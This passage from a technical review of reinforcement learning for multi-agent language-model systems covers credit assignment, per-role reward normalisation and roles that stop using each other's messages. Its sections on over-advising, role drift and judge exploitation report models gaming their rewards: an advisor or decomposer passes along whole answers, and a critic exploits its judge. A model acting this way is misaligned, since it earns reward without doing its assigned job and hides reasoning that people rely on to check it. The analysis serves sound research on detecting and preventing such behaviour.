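| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 | Not reported |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but are only 5 to 11 problems out of 500, and each figure comes from a single run. With GSPO, a related training algorithm, a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored lower with CCPO (84.4%) than with the shared reward (87.0%).

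Blanking the Thinker's text lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solvers seem to have benefited from that text. But this test does not show whether better texts earned more reward than worse ones.

#### Bias in the credit and bias in the gradient

Chen and colleagues show that removing a message gives a biased estimate of its advantage. In the running example, suppose the solver follows every hint and 70% of the hints are good. It succeeds 72% of the time with hints and 60% without them.

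| | Expected reward | Advantage over the average hint | Credit compared with no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good hint | 0.90 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Poor hint | 0.30 | −0.42 | −0.30 |

Comparing with no hint raises both credits by 0.12, the average benefit of having a hint. If the solver ignores hints completely, the total variation bound given earlier implies that the bias and the expected credit of every hint are both zero.

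The bias is the same for every hint on a problem, so it does not distort the hint-writer's expected gradient. Li and colleagues prove this when the solo result does not depend on the message, a condition that holds here because the Solver never sees the Thinker's text in the solo run. The two papers are consistent because one concerns the size of a message's credit and the other concerns the direction of the update.

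Noise is a bigger problem. If the solver ignores the hints and succeeds 60% of the time, the attempts with and without a hint will have different outcomes 48% of the time by chance. The difference between the two rewards has a variance of 0.48, twice the variance of the reward from the hinted attempt alone.

Li and colleagues also prove that subtracting the solo reward can reduce the variance of the gradient compared with subtracting nothing. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average, which is usually a more accurate baseline than one solo attempt. Since CCPO also normalises its credits within each problem, its separate solo attempts add noise but no further information about which text was best.

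The method also changes the Solver's reward, which now combines its success with and without the Thinker. The weight on joint success rises when the Thinker has helped and falls when it has done harm. The published gains may therefore come partly from the Solver's new incentive rather than from better credit assignment for the Thinker.

### Normalising rewards for each role

In ordinary GRPO for several roles, every message in a run gets the run's advantage. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, argue that this can destabilise training when some roles act more often than others. Their method calculates

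$$A_{i,k}=\frac{R_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where Rᵢ is the reward of run i, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards attached to role k's outputs. A run counts once for each time the role acts in it.

In a hypothetical search system, a verifier decides whether to look for more information. Four runs succeed after one verifier decision each, and a fifth fails after four decisions. GRPO gives each decision +0.5 in the successful runs and −2 in the failed run, so the negative updates far outweigh the positive ones. Dr. MAS normalizes rewards across the verifier's eight decisions, half of which were in successful runs, so it gives +1 and −1 instead.

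If each role acts exactly once per run, all roles have the same list of rewards and Dr. MAS is identical to GRPO. This applies to the hint-writer and solver when the trainer runs the solver once per hint.

Feng and colleagues tested a solver and verifier on maths, and a verifier, searcher and answerer on questions that require a search engine. The figures are average accuracies over several benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

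| Task and model | Shared weights, GRPO | Shared weights, Dr. MAS | Separate weights, GRPO | Separate weights, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The largest gain by far is in the last row, with separate weights. There, the system learned under ordinary GRPO to stop calling the search agent. A role that never acts produces no data, so it cannot learn even if its work would be valuable. Normalising by role avoided this. Using only the role's own mean raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, and using only its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%.

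Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to large gradients. In their theory, a role's gradient can grow without limit as its rewards diverge from those of the whole group. But with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of five, a GRPO advantage always lies between -2 and 2, so this effect can at most double the typical size of a role's update, and any larger spike would need another cause.

#### Louder noise for an ignored role

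Normalising by role can also make an ignored role's noise larger. Suppose the trainer tries each hint 16 times and uses the average result as the hint's reward. If the solver ignores the hints and succeeds 60% of the time, these averages differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.49 for single rewards.

Dividing both roles' advantages by 0.49 would give the hint-writer's advantages a typical size of 0.25. Dividing them by their own standard deviation gives a typical size of about 1, which is four times as large. In general, with c attempts per hint, separate normalisation makes them √c times as large. If the solver instead followed every hint, the common divisor of 0.49 would give the hint-writer's advantages a typical size of 0.64. A common divisor therefore lets the hint-writer's updates shrink as the signal disappears, while separate normalisation keeps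 them the same size.

In Feng and colleagues' formula, the expected squared length of a role's update after normalisation depends mainly on the role's scores, and hardly at all on whether its outputs affect the reward. Their experiments track the size of each role's gradient, which became smaller and steadier, but an ignored role could also have a small, steady gradient made entirely of noise. None of the experiments in this section measures how normalisation affects a role whose output other roles ignore.

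### Grouping by role and turn, and adding local scores

Zhao and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO, compares only outputs that respond to the same prompt. At each turn, every role writes four candidates, and the system scores them immediately and continues from the one with the highest reward. C3 would instead run the task to its end from each candidate, which is slower but captures effects that appear only later.

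Each candidate's reward is

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{team}}+r_{\text{local}},$$

with α set to 1. The local reward depends on the role's own task. On planning tasks, accuracy rose from between 14% and 47% for a single agent trained with GRPO to between 96% and 99.5% for a team trained with AT-GRPO. The average gain was 3.9 to 7.6 points on coding and 9.0 to 17.9 points on maths. These comparisons change the number of agents, the workflow, the rewards and the grouping at once, so they do not show how much the grouping contributed.

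If one role ignores another's output, grouping alone gives the ignored role nothing to learn from, because its four candidates all have the same expected team reward. The local reward can still differ between candidates, which can keep the role competent at its own task, but it does not train the role to produce output that helps the role that reads it.

Li and colleagues' other method, SEPO, has a related weakness. Each role rates its own contribution and the other's, and the trainer uses the ratings to adjust a reward of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A role with a higher-than-usual rating gets a little more after a success and a little less after a failure. If the solver ignores the hints and succeeds with probability p, a rating bonus of b changes the hint-writer's expected reward by

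$$0.2\,(2p-1)\,b.$$

The hint-writer would then be rewarded for appearing helpful if the solver usually succeeds, and for appearing unhelpful if the solver usually fails. In either case, the reward would not depend on whether the hints were good.

### What more attempts can recover

The running example shows how much repeated attempts can help. The trainer tries one good hint and one poor hint equally often and favours the one with more successes. The last four columns give the chance that it favours the good hint, excluding ties, when the solver follows hints with probability f.

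| Attempts per hint | Solver runs | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.1 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 99% | 88% | 59% | 50% |
| 16 | 32 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 66% | 50% |
| 64 | 128 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 77% | 50% |
| 256 | 512 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% | 50% |

When the solver follows a tenth of the hints, the trainer needs about 350 attempts per hint to be right 95% of the time. One attempt is enough when the solver follows every hint. If the solver follows none, the trainer does no better than chance, no matter how many attempts it makes.

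The trainer can spread those runs over more than two hints. In this example, if the trainer knows the average success rate, the error in the hint-writer's gradient depends only on the total number of solver runs. At f = 0.1, about 266 runs bring the error down to the size of the gradient, whether the trainer tries 266 hints once each or a few hints many times. Repeated attempts are most useful when hints take a lot of compute to write or when someone needs to know which particular hint was good.

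This takes much more compute in long workflows. The ten-agent chain needs 65 continuations per message, so comparing four opening messages would take 260 runs of the remaining agents for a single problem.

Chen and colleagues examined 12 decisions from a trained system and found four in which every alternative earned the same reward, leaving C3 no difference to measure. One was a simple conversion to polar coordinates that the Actor always got right. In another of the 12, all eight of the Reasoner's plans for a counting problem led to wrong answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that credit for individual decisions cannot help when the role never writes a plan that works.

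Problems of a different difficulty could restore the signal in those cases, but not necessarily when a solver ignores its hints. In the two-variable illustration of how a solver learns to ignore hints, credit assignment was already perfect because both roles followed the exact slope of the expected reward, yet the pair that started with mostly poor hints still collapsed. More accurate credit could help a pair whose hints would have become worth following if noise had not slowed the hint-writer down, but it could not help this pair, because the solver was correctly learning that the current hints were not worth following.

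## Can the downstream role be made to use what it is given?

In the two-variable illustration, the solver gains from following hints only if 0.3 + 0.6a − p is positive, where a is the share of good hints and p is the solver's success rate when working alone. More precise credit does not change this expression. Other remedies change it by lowering p or adding a reward for using the hints. Freezing the solver instead prevents it from responding to the incentive.

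### Rewarding answers only when a hint is present

RLAD, a method by Qu and colleagues, directly tries to stop a solver from ignoring the abstractions it is given. It trains the abstraction-writer and the solver as separate models because an attempt with one shared model failed. The researchers predicted three ways training could fail. The solver might ignore the abstractions, or it might be too strong or too weak to provide a reward signal. The abstraction-writer might also solve the problem itself and pass on the result, which would earn a high reward without being a useful abstraction.

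Their remedy for the ignoring solver is to train it on a mixture of problems with and without abstractions, using the reward

$$r(x,z,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if there is no abstraction,}\\ \mathrm{Acc}(y) & \text{if there is an abstraction } z,\end{cases}$$

where Acc(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer to a bare problem earns nothing.

The solver learns nothing from the zero reward itself, because groups with equal rewards produce no reward update. Without a KL penalty, giving zero reward would be much the same as leaving out the bare problems, but with one, training still pulls the solver's answers to those problems towards the reference model's. The solver can then get more reward only by behaving differently when it has an abstraction, and Qu and colleagues conclude that it must learn to use the abstraction carefully.

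Even under this rule, the solver could still ignore what an abstraction says and treat the presence of any abstraction as a cue to reason better. It would match the reference model on problems without an abstraction and earn a high reward on problems with one, but every abstraction for a given problem would have the same expected reward. The writer would then have no signal to learn from, because it learns from differences between abstractions and the rule only distinguishes having an abstraction from having none.

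The KL penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and it did not keep the solver's unaided ability at its starting level. Unaided accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by about four points, as much as under ordinary reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues suspect that skills learned with abstractions generalised to problems given without them, but they do not establish the mechanism.

#### What RLAD achieved

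The table gives accuracy with abstractions on AIME 2025 and on a set of hard problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Each solver received four abstractions per problem. "Best" counts only the most successful of the four. Ordinary reinforcement learning means DAPO, a variant of GRPO, trained without abstractions.

| Solver | AIME, average | AIME, best | Hard set, average | Hard set, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
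| Before reinforcement learning | 36.25 | 40.00 | 22.14 | 32.50 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 34.90 | 39.79 | 21.88 | 33.54 |
| RLAD | 42.45 | 48.33 | 24.84 | 35.54 |

On AIME, RLAD leads ordinary reinforcement learning by 7.6 points when both solvers receive abstractions. The ordinary solver does better without them, at 37.92%, so the fairer lead is about 4.5 points. Some of the gap between the best and average abstraction may be luck, because the best is picked from four results. The gap would be encouraging for the writer role if it reflected real differences in quality.

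The researchers asked o4-mini whether a solution closely followed a given abstraction, for 200 pairs. Solutions written with that abstraction in the prompt followed it more often than solutions written with a different abstraction or none. The comparison with a different abstraction works like a swapping test and suggests that the trained solver used the abstraction's content. Solutions written with the same abstraction also resembled each other more than solutions written with different ones. Both tests examined only the trained solver, so they don't show whether training made it more or less responsive to abstractions.

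The ablation results in the table, also for AIME 2025, support the reward rule less strongly. "Curriculum" means training on easy problems first, then medium ones.

| Bare problems in training | Reward for solving them | Curriculum | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Ordinary | No | 36.51 | 42.29 |
| Left out | None to give | No | 37.08 | 42.50 |
| Included | Zero | No | 37.50 | 43.33 |
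| Included | Zero | Yes | 42.45 | 48.33 |

Removing the reward for bare problems added one point compared with rewarding them, and 0.4 points compared with leaving them out. With 30 problems, neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The curriculum added five points. Qu and colleagues call the combination of bare problems and zero reward critical, but most of the gain in their table comes from the curriculum. They did not report adherence for the weaker versions, so there is no evidence that the solver would have ignored abstractions without the zero-reward rule.

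The experiment also avoided the conditions in which collapse would develop. Running the solver on every new abstraction during training would have taken too much compute, so the abstraction-writer learned offline from scored batches. Its reward therefore could not shrink from one update to the next as the solver changed.

The researchers told the writer not to reveal the solution and had another model check for leaked answers. For each abstraction used as a training example, they also confirmed that a model given the abstraction without the problem never found the answer in 16 attempts. This test catches a stated answer, but it would miss a complete recipe that needs only the numbers from the problem. After training, the writer produced noticeably more abstractions that a classifier model labelled as procedures to follow without further insight. These may be excellent abstractions, but they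 also move work from the solver to the writer.

### Holding the reader fixed

A frozen solver cannot learn to ignore hints. In the illustration, 20% of the hints are good at the start and the solver follows 20% of all hints. If both roles learn from there, the pair collapses. If the solver is frozen, the hint-writer's incentive stays constant and all its hints are good after 14 updates. The success rate is then only 66%, because the solver still ignores four hints in five. But following hints now gets the solver more reward than ignoring them, so if the trainer unfreezes it, it follows every hint after six more updates and succeeds 90% of the time. Freezing would not help if the solver ignored every hint from the start.

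#### Planners for frozen executors

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained a planner this way for simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. Two frozen executors try each task with and without the plan. Both come from the same base model, but one has already learned the tasks and the other has not. The plan's reward from each executor is

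$$\hat R=\begin{cases}(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m} & \text{if the executor completes more of the task with the plan,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where n is the number of steps without the plan, m is the number with it, and α is a positive constant. The planner's total reward is the sum for the two executors, plus 1 if its output has the required format.

The trained planner raised the average score of an untrained Llama 3.1 8B executor from 39.5 to 59.4. It also helped executors it had not been trained with, raising GPT-4.1 from 75.5 to 82.2 and GPT-5 from 84.5 to 88.1. A planner trained with fixed executors can therefore help other executors, although the stronger ones gained less.

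If an executor already completes a task perfectly, a plan gets no reward, however many steps it saves. Plans can also get a reward by chance. If an executor ignored its plans and succeeded 60% of the time, 24% of the plans would still get a reward, because the executor would happen to succeed with the plan and fail without it. Judging one plan also takes up to four runs of a long task.

#### A fixed reader for wiki edits

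*WikiLoop* trains its Navigator role to search the wiki, then freezes a copy of it. The Builder then proposes edits. Before and after each edit, the frozen copy answers up to three queries that the edit should help and two that it should not affect. The Builder's reward is the improvement on the first set, minus penalties for damage to the second and for large or badly structured edits.

The next table compares this reward with simpler ones. Utility combines answer accuracy, the share of the needed evidence found, and the amount of searching. The second Navigator came from a separate training run and was not used to train the Builder.

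| Builder's training | Accuracy gain on target queries | Utility gain, frozen Navigator | Utility gain, second Navigator | Damage to other queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.9 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Paid for utility after the edit | 6.2 | 0.054 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Paid for the change in utility | 12.8 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| Change in utility, with penalty for damage | 12.1 | 0.111 | 0.084 | 0.016 |

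Rewarding the Builder for the change in utility, rather than for the utility after the edit, doubled the gain. This is surprising because GRPO compares edits to the same wiki, so subtracting the same starting utility from all of them should not alter their advantages. The reason may be that doing nothing earns a fixed reward of zero. If that rule also applied when the Builder was rewarded for the utility after the edit, almost any edit would have beaten doing nothing, including a harmful one. Chance may also have contributed, because each version had only one training run.

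About three quarters of the utility gain carried over to the second Navigator. The two Navigators differ only in their random seed, so this is a mild test of transfer, but the loss of the remaining quarter suggests that the Builder learned partly to suit its own evaluator.

The Navigator also gains little by ignoring the wiki, because without any documents the base model answers 3.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.6% for the full system. The drawback of freezing is that the Builder keeps learning from the old Navigator even in the final stage, when the current Navigator is still changing. The Builder therefore never learns which edits an improved Navigator could use, and *WikiLoop* leaves that kind of mutual adaptation to future work.

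#### Advisors to a model that nobody can retrain

Sometimes the reader can't be trained because its owner sells access to it but not its weights. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to advise GPT-4o mini. In one task, GPT-4o mini wrote reviews for people whose preferred length was available only to the reward function. Advice raised the average reward from about 0.47 to 0.96 out of 1. In another task, it raised the share of reviews at the preferred reading level from 58% to 100%. On MATH-500, where GPT-4o mini could already work out the answers by itself, accuracy rose only from 62% to 65%.

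A fixed reader also gives the advisor time to learn slowly. When the advisor's prompt gave no clue that length mattered, its reward was 0.749 after five passes through the training data, but it nearly caught up after 25 more. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet followed the advice about as well as GPT-4o mini, so it was not specific to one reader. Training on 400 examples took about 64,000 calls to the reader and cost around $10, though a more expensive reader would raise the cost considerably.

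The maths experiments showed the main way to game such a reward. The advisor often wrote out the whole solution, and GPT-4o mini repeated it or changed it slightly. Asawa and colleagues call this "over-advising". In a translation task, the advisor gave the reader several complete translations to choose from, and the score rose from 28.1 to 43.7. Any test of influence would show that the reader depends heavily on such messages, because it is copying them. Deleting answers from the advice might help, but the researchers note that over-advising isn't always undesirable. The combined system still becomes more accurate, and the reader keeps its other abilities.

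### Paying the writer when the reader follows

A final score can improve for reasons unrelated to the message. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a critic only for improvements that its critique seems to have caused. An actor writes a first draft, the critic writes four critiques of it, and the actor produces one revision for each. A 120-billion-parameter judge model receives the task, draft, critique and revision together. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the task. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10 as the critic's reward.

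The researchers compared different kinds of feedback by giving each to the same actor before training it. The table gives the average gain over a first draft that scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks.

| Feedback given to the actor | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
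| Critique from the untrained 120-billion-weight model | +1.49 |
| Critic paid for how good the critique looks | +1.90 |
| Critic paid for a better revision | +2.11 |
| Critic paid for a followed and successful critique | +2.78 |

Replacing a draft's critique with one written for another draft removed the benefit, so the actor was using the content of the critiques. Rewarding uptake added 0.67 points over rewarding the outcome alone. This advantage shrank after the researchers trained the actor on its improved drafts, with final scores of 75.96 for the uptake reward and 75.63 for the outcome reward alone.

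Alternating between training the critic and training the actor for three rounds raised the score to 76.72. This is evidence for keeping a critic up to date, but it does not test whether the actor keeps using critiques. The actor's training examples contain the task and two possible responses, without the critique. The actor therefore learns to write the better response immediately, and its training neither rewards nor punishes attention to critiques.

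The method needs a large judge for every revision, and the critic can learn to exploit that judge. The critic could ask for trivial changes that are easy to make, so the judge also considers whether the weakness matters. The critic could also include the replacement text in the critique, which is like giving a hint that contains the answer. As a partial check on the judge, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions, and it agreed with the judge on 78% of the comparisons in which neither gave a tie.

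Rewarding a critic when the actor follows its critiques doesn't by itself restore the learning signal if the actor ignores them all. Every critique then scores badly for the same reason, and the critic can learn at most to write critiques that look more valid.

#### A reward that looks like uptake

*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) trains a critic for a model that detects sarcasm in posts with images. The critic earns +1 if its feedback leads a frozen copy of the detector to correct a wrong answer, −1 if the detector abandons a right one, and 0 otherwise. *ProCrit* then freezes the critic and trains the detector. The stated aim of training one model at a time is to avoid the instability of training both at once.

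This part of the reward ranks critiques exactly as the correctness of the final answer would, because GRPO compares critiques of the same draft. If the draft is wrong, a right revision earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the draft is right, a right revision earns 0 and a wrong one earns −1. The difference is 1 in both cases. Feedback that the detector ignored would still earn credit if a second attempt happened to succeed.

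#### Bonuses for influence

Earlier work with small networks paid for influence directly. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a bonus for each message m that changed another agent's next action:

$$c(m)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a\mid m,s)\,\|\,p(a\mid s)\big).$$

Here s is the other agent's observation, a is its action, and p(a | s) is the probability of that action, averaged over the messages it might have received. The bonus, averaged over messages, is the causal influence of communication defined earlier.

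In two games about sharing a limited supply of apples, agents with the bonus learned faster and collected more apples in total for most of training. In one game, the best results came when the part of the network that wrote messages was trained only on the bonus. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar bonus, based on how an agent's actions affect what happens to the others.

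Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that actions can influence others in harmful ways, but argue that messages are safer because the listener earns only the game's reward, so it can ignore messages and will change its behaviour only if they help. That is reasonable to expect of a listener that has finished learning, but not of the language models that Gong and colleagues tested, which gave up correct answers when they read wrong ones. An influence bonus would reward a hint-writer for persuading a listener to make that mistake. The bonus also cannot restart communication once it has stopped, because it is zero for every message when the listener ignores them all.

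### Paying the reader to listen

A bonus for the listener can restart it. Eccles and colleagues add this term to the listener's loss, which training tries to minimise:

$$L=-\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\bar\pi(a\mid x')\big|.$$

The history x includes the messages, and x′ is the same history without them. A second output of the network, π̄, learns the listener's average behaviour given only x′. The loss falls as the listener's response to the actual messages moves away from that average. The researchers also tried KL divergence but found training more stable with absolute differences.

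In the illustration, a bonus that added 0.2 to the solver's incentive to follow hints would lower the threshold from 50% good hints to 17%. The pair that started with 20% good hints and collapsed would then recover, and the trainer could remove the bonus once more than half the hints were good. Until then, the solver would follow hints that lower its success rate.

The bonus rewards any response to the hint, including a useless one. A language model could get it by repeating phrases from the hint and then solving the problem as before. Measuring the response in the final answer would prevent this, but would also reward the solver for following bad hints. Eccles and colleagues tested their bonus on small networks that had to invent a code. A pretrained solver can already interpret its hints, so the bonus might help less and make a solver that already tends to follow hints more likely to follow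 bad ones.

### Changing what the reader sees

A solver that lacks essential information has to rely on the message, and some systems are designed this way. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), a language model translates a planning task into PDDL, a formal language for such tasks, and a conventional program searches for a plan. The program receives only the translation, so it cannot use the original request instead. But it also cannot check the translation against that request, so a translation that described an easier task than the user wanted could also succeed.

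Hiding the maths problem from a language-model solver would have a similar effect, since even poor hints would be worth following. But the hint-writer would have to restate the problem, and the simplest reliable message would then be the answer. The solver would also be less able to catch mistakes in the hints. Gong and colleagues found that messages mattered more to readers without evidence of their own, which makes a wrong message more dangerous.

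A milder approach is to let the reader see the task but give the writer information the reader lacks. The hidden preferences in Asawa and colleagues' experiments worked this way, and advice helped far more there than on MATH-500. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding information, but it is consistent with the earlier argument that a reader who can work everything out has little use for a writer.

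*SAGE* (2026) instead hides bad messages. A critic scores each plan from 0 to 1, and the solver sees only plans that score at least 0.3. If the critic scores accurately, more of the plans the solver sees will be useful, which gives it more reason to follow them. Half of the planner's reward comes from the critic's score and half from correct formatting. The planner can therefore keep learning even if the solver ignores it, but its reward doesn't measure whether a plan helped, so it could learn to write plans that score well without helping the solver.

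*Learning to Communicate* (2026) takes the opposite approach and instructs its solver, in the prompt, to ignore unhelpful context from earlier agents. This is sound advice for a solver that can recognise bad messages, and in the illustration such a solver never needs to ignore every message. A solver that cannot tell good messages from bad might respond by discounting them all.

### Choosing problems the reader cannot solve alone

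The trainer can also keep the problem visible but use hints only where the solver fails without them. In *Teach to Learn*, a model that fails a problem eight times reads the reference solution, writes four hints and makes eight attempts with each, which adds 32 attempts for every failed problem. The solver almost never succeeds on these problems without a hint, so it loses almost nothing by following one.

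There is a second cost, because the model may get better at solving with hints than without them. *Teach to Learn* counters this by multiplying the advantages of hinted attempts by

$$\beta=\mathrm{clip}(\kappa\,q^{\gamma},\,0,\,1),\qquad q=\frac{\text{share of problems with no success}}{\text{share with no success}+\text{share with mixed results}}.$$

Both shares are running averages, and κ and γ are constants. The weight on hinted attempts falls as more problems produce both successes and failures without help.

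The table gives the average accuracy of an eight-billion-weight model on nine maths benchmarks, all without hints at test time.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no hints | 47.58 |
| Hints with a fixed weight | 44.96 |
| Hints with a weight that falls on a straight line | 48.25 |
| Hints with the adaptive weight | 53.76 |
| Adaptive weight, but no training in hint-writing | 50.16 |

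With a fixed weight, hints left the model worse off than if it had never seen any. So making a solver depend on its hints can damage the ability they were meant to build.

Leaks are a particular risk in this design because the hint-writer is given the solution and the solver has no working method of its own. The reward for a hint includes the rise in the success rate and a measure of how the hint changes the probability of the successful solution. *Teach to Learn* borrows this measure from Xia and colleagues, who wanted hints whose benefits would last after the hint was removed.

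Training the model to write hints added 3.6 points. Better hints may have given the solver more useful practice, which would mean the hint-writer had a real reward signal. But the two roles share weights, so learning to explain solutions may have made the model better at finding them, whether or not its hints improved. Giving the solver different hints for the same problem at several points in training would help separate these explanations.

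## When is an ignored role a problem?

The remedies described so far are meant for cases where the downstream role should use what it reads. If following a message lowers the success rate, the solver should ignore it, and the simplest fix is to remove the role that writes it. Designers also add some roles for reasons that the final reward doesn't measure, such as producing steps that a person can check, and these roles can stop serving their purpose while the score goes up.

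### When to drop the role

In their work on CCPO, Li and colleagues used MATH500 to compare a Solver that reads a Thinker's text with the same Solver working alone. For some model pairings, the Solver scored higher alone, so the Thinker's text made its answers worse on balance. A shared reward would still have credited the Thinker whenever the Solver succeeded despite that text.

Training does not always make the extra role worthwhile. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a single model trained with GRPO and from a Thinker and Solver trained with CCPO.

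| Base model | MATH500, alone | MATH500, pair | Gaokao2023en, alone | Gaokao2023en, pair | MinervaMath, alone | MinervaMath, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.8 | 61.0 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 53.4 | 11.0 | 39.5 | 8.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 77.6 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 28.3 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.0 | 79.4 | 51.1 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 27.9 |

The pair scores higher than the single model on MATH500 with every base model. On the other two benchmarks, the 7B model does slightly better alone. The pair also needs twice as many trained weights and an extra text for every problem. Llama's large gap on Gaokao2023en is weak evidence of learned collaboration, because it was already there before training (3.4% alone and 36.1% as a pair).

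CCPO has a mild version of dropping the role built in, because the Solver's reward puts less weight on joint success when the Thinker has done harm. That weight is

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/\sigma}},$$

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the Thinker's credit, the joint reward minus the solo reward. Suppose the Thinker spoils 11% of the answers and never repairs one. Then μ is −0.11, σ is 0.31 and g is 0.41, so even a purely harmful Thinker keeps about two fifths of the weight.

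If a solver does better alone, the messages it currently receives are bad, but the role that writes them may still be useful. In the two-variable illustration, a solver that follows every hint when only 20% are good succeeds 42% of the time, compared with 60% alone, so it should ignore the hints. If all the hints were good, it would succeed 90% of the time. Removing the hint-writer is therefore right only if training cannot raise the share of good hints enough for following them to beat working alone.

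### Role drift

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, studied roles that matter for more than the score. They use "role drift" for a change in which a role stops doing its assigned job while the whole system's accuracy holds or improves. Their formal definition compares the model's predictions under two prompts, the role prompt s_r and a neutral prompt s_0 that leaves out the role's special instructions. For the text so far, h, and a possible next token v, the role utility is

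$$u_\theta(h,v)=\ln p_\theta(v\mid h,s_r)-\ln p_\theta(v\mid h,s_0).$$

This quantity is positive for tokens that the role prompt makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Role drift is a shift in this quantity during training. The researchers built a separate behavioural test for each of two systems to find out what such a shift means in practice.

#### A reader that relies less on its evidence

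The first system answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. One language model writes a search query, a fixed search program fetches a passage, and a second model, the Reader, gets the passage and answers the question. Both models have three billion parameters. Because the search program sometimes fetches the wrong passage, it is often safer for the Reader to answer from memory, and a reward for the final answer favours doing so.

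Cao and colleagues tested whether the Reader used its passages by altering them. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The real passages place both in California, and the altered ones place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a Reader that uses them should change its answer from yes to no. Before reinforcement learning, the Reader's answer matched the altered evidence 86% of the time. Afterwards it matched 54% or 59% of the time (the paper gives both figures), close to the 50.6% expected of a Reader that ignores passages.

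This is the closest published case to a solver that learns to ignore its hints. As the Reader responds less to passages, the query-writer's reward depends less on its queries. However, Cao and colleagues did not measure that reward signal, and the queries affect the Reader only indirectly, through the passages a search program retrieves.

The size of the drift is also uncertain. If the Reader answers from correct memory whenever it disregards the passage, it gets every such altered question wrong, so a score of 59% means it still follows the evidence 59% of the time. If it guesses instead, the same score means it follows the evidence only about 17% of the time. Passages still mattered, since replacing the fetched passage with an unrelated one cut the drifted Reader's accuracy from 44.7% to 18.7%.

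#### A decomposer that gives away the answers

In the second system, a Decomposer with seven billion weights reads a question and supporting passages and splits the question into simpler ones. A Solver with half a billion weights answers them in order. The Decomposer is supposed to refer to earlier answers by number, as in "What is the population of #1?", instead of naming the country. Cao and colleagues chose a weak Solver partly to put more pressure on the Decomposer to do its work.

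The share of sub-questions containing an answer rose from 14% to 60%, tripling during the fifth pass through the data. In one example, the Decomposer had to find a county that borders the one containing Imperial, Texas. It looked up Imperial's county itself, then asked the Solver which other county "Pecos County, Texas" borders.

This is the over-advising that Asawa and colleagues described, and an influence test would not flag it.

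#### What accuracy does not measure

Designers add a search step so that the system can answer questions about facts that have changed or that the model never learned. A Reader that answers from memory loses this benefit, though it may be more accurate on the original questions. If the designer's rule is that documents override memory, the altered passages test for this loss.

Splitting up a question lets several cheap solvers work at once and lets a person check each step. If the Decomposer has already found the answers, the solvers have no work left to share, and the sub-questions no longer show how the system reached its conclusion. Cao and colleagues add that such a shortcut may fail with a different solver or with unfamiliar questions, though they did not test either case.

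### Role Anchor

Their remedy, Role Anchor, penalises changes in the role prompt's effect. At each position t in an output, the training code takes the five tokens that the current model considers most likely. It calculates their role utilities under the current weights and under a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. It then subtracts the average over the five tokens from each set, giving the centred utilities ū, and computes

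$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{role}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{v}\big(\bar u_\theta(h_t,v)-\bar u_{\text{ref}}(h_t,v)\big)^2\right].$$

Training maximises the expected reward minus λ times this penalty, summed over the roles. Centring matters because adding the same constant to every token's utility doesn't change the role prompt's relative preferences. Without centring, the penalty could hinder ordinary improvement at the task.

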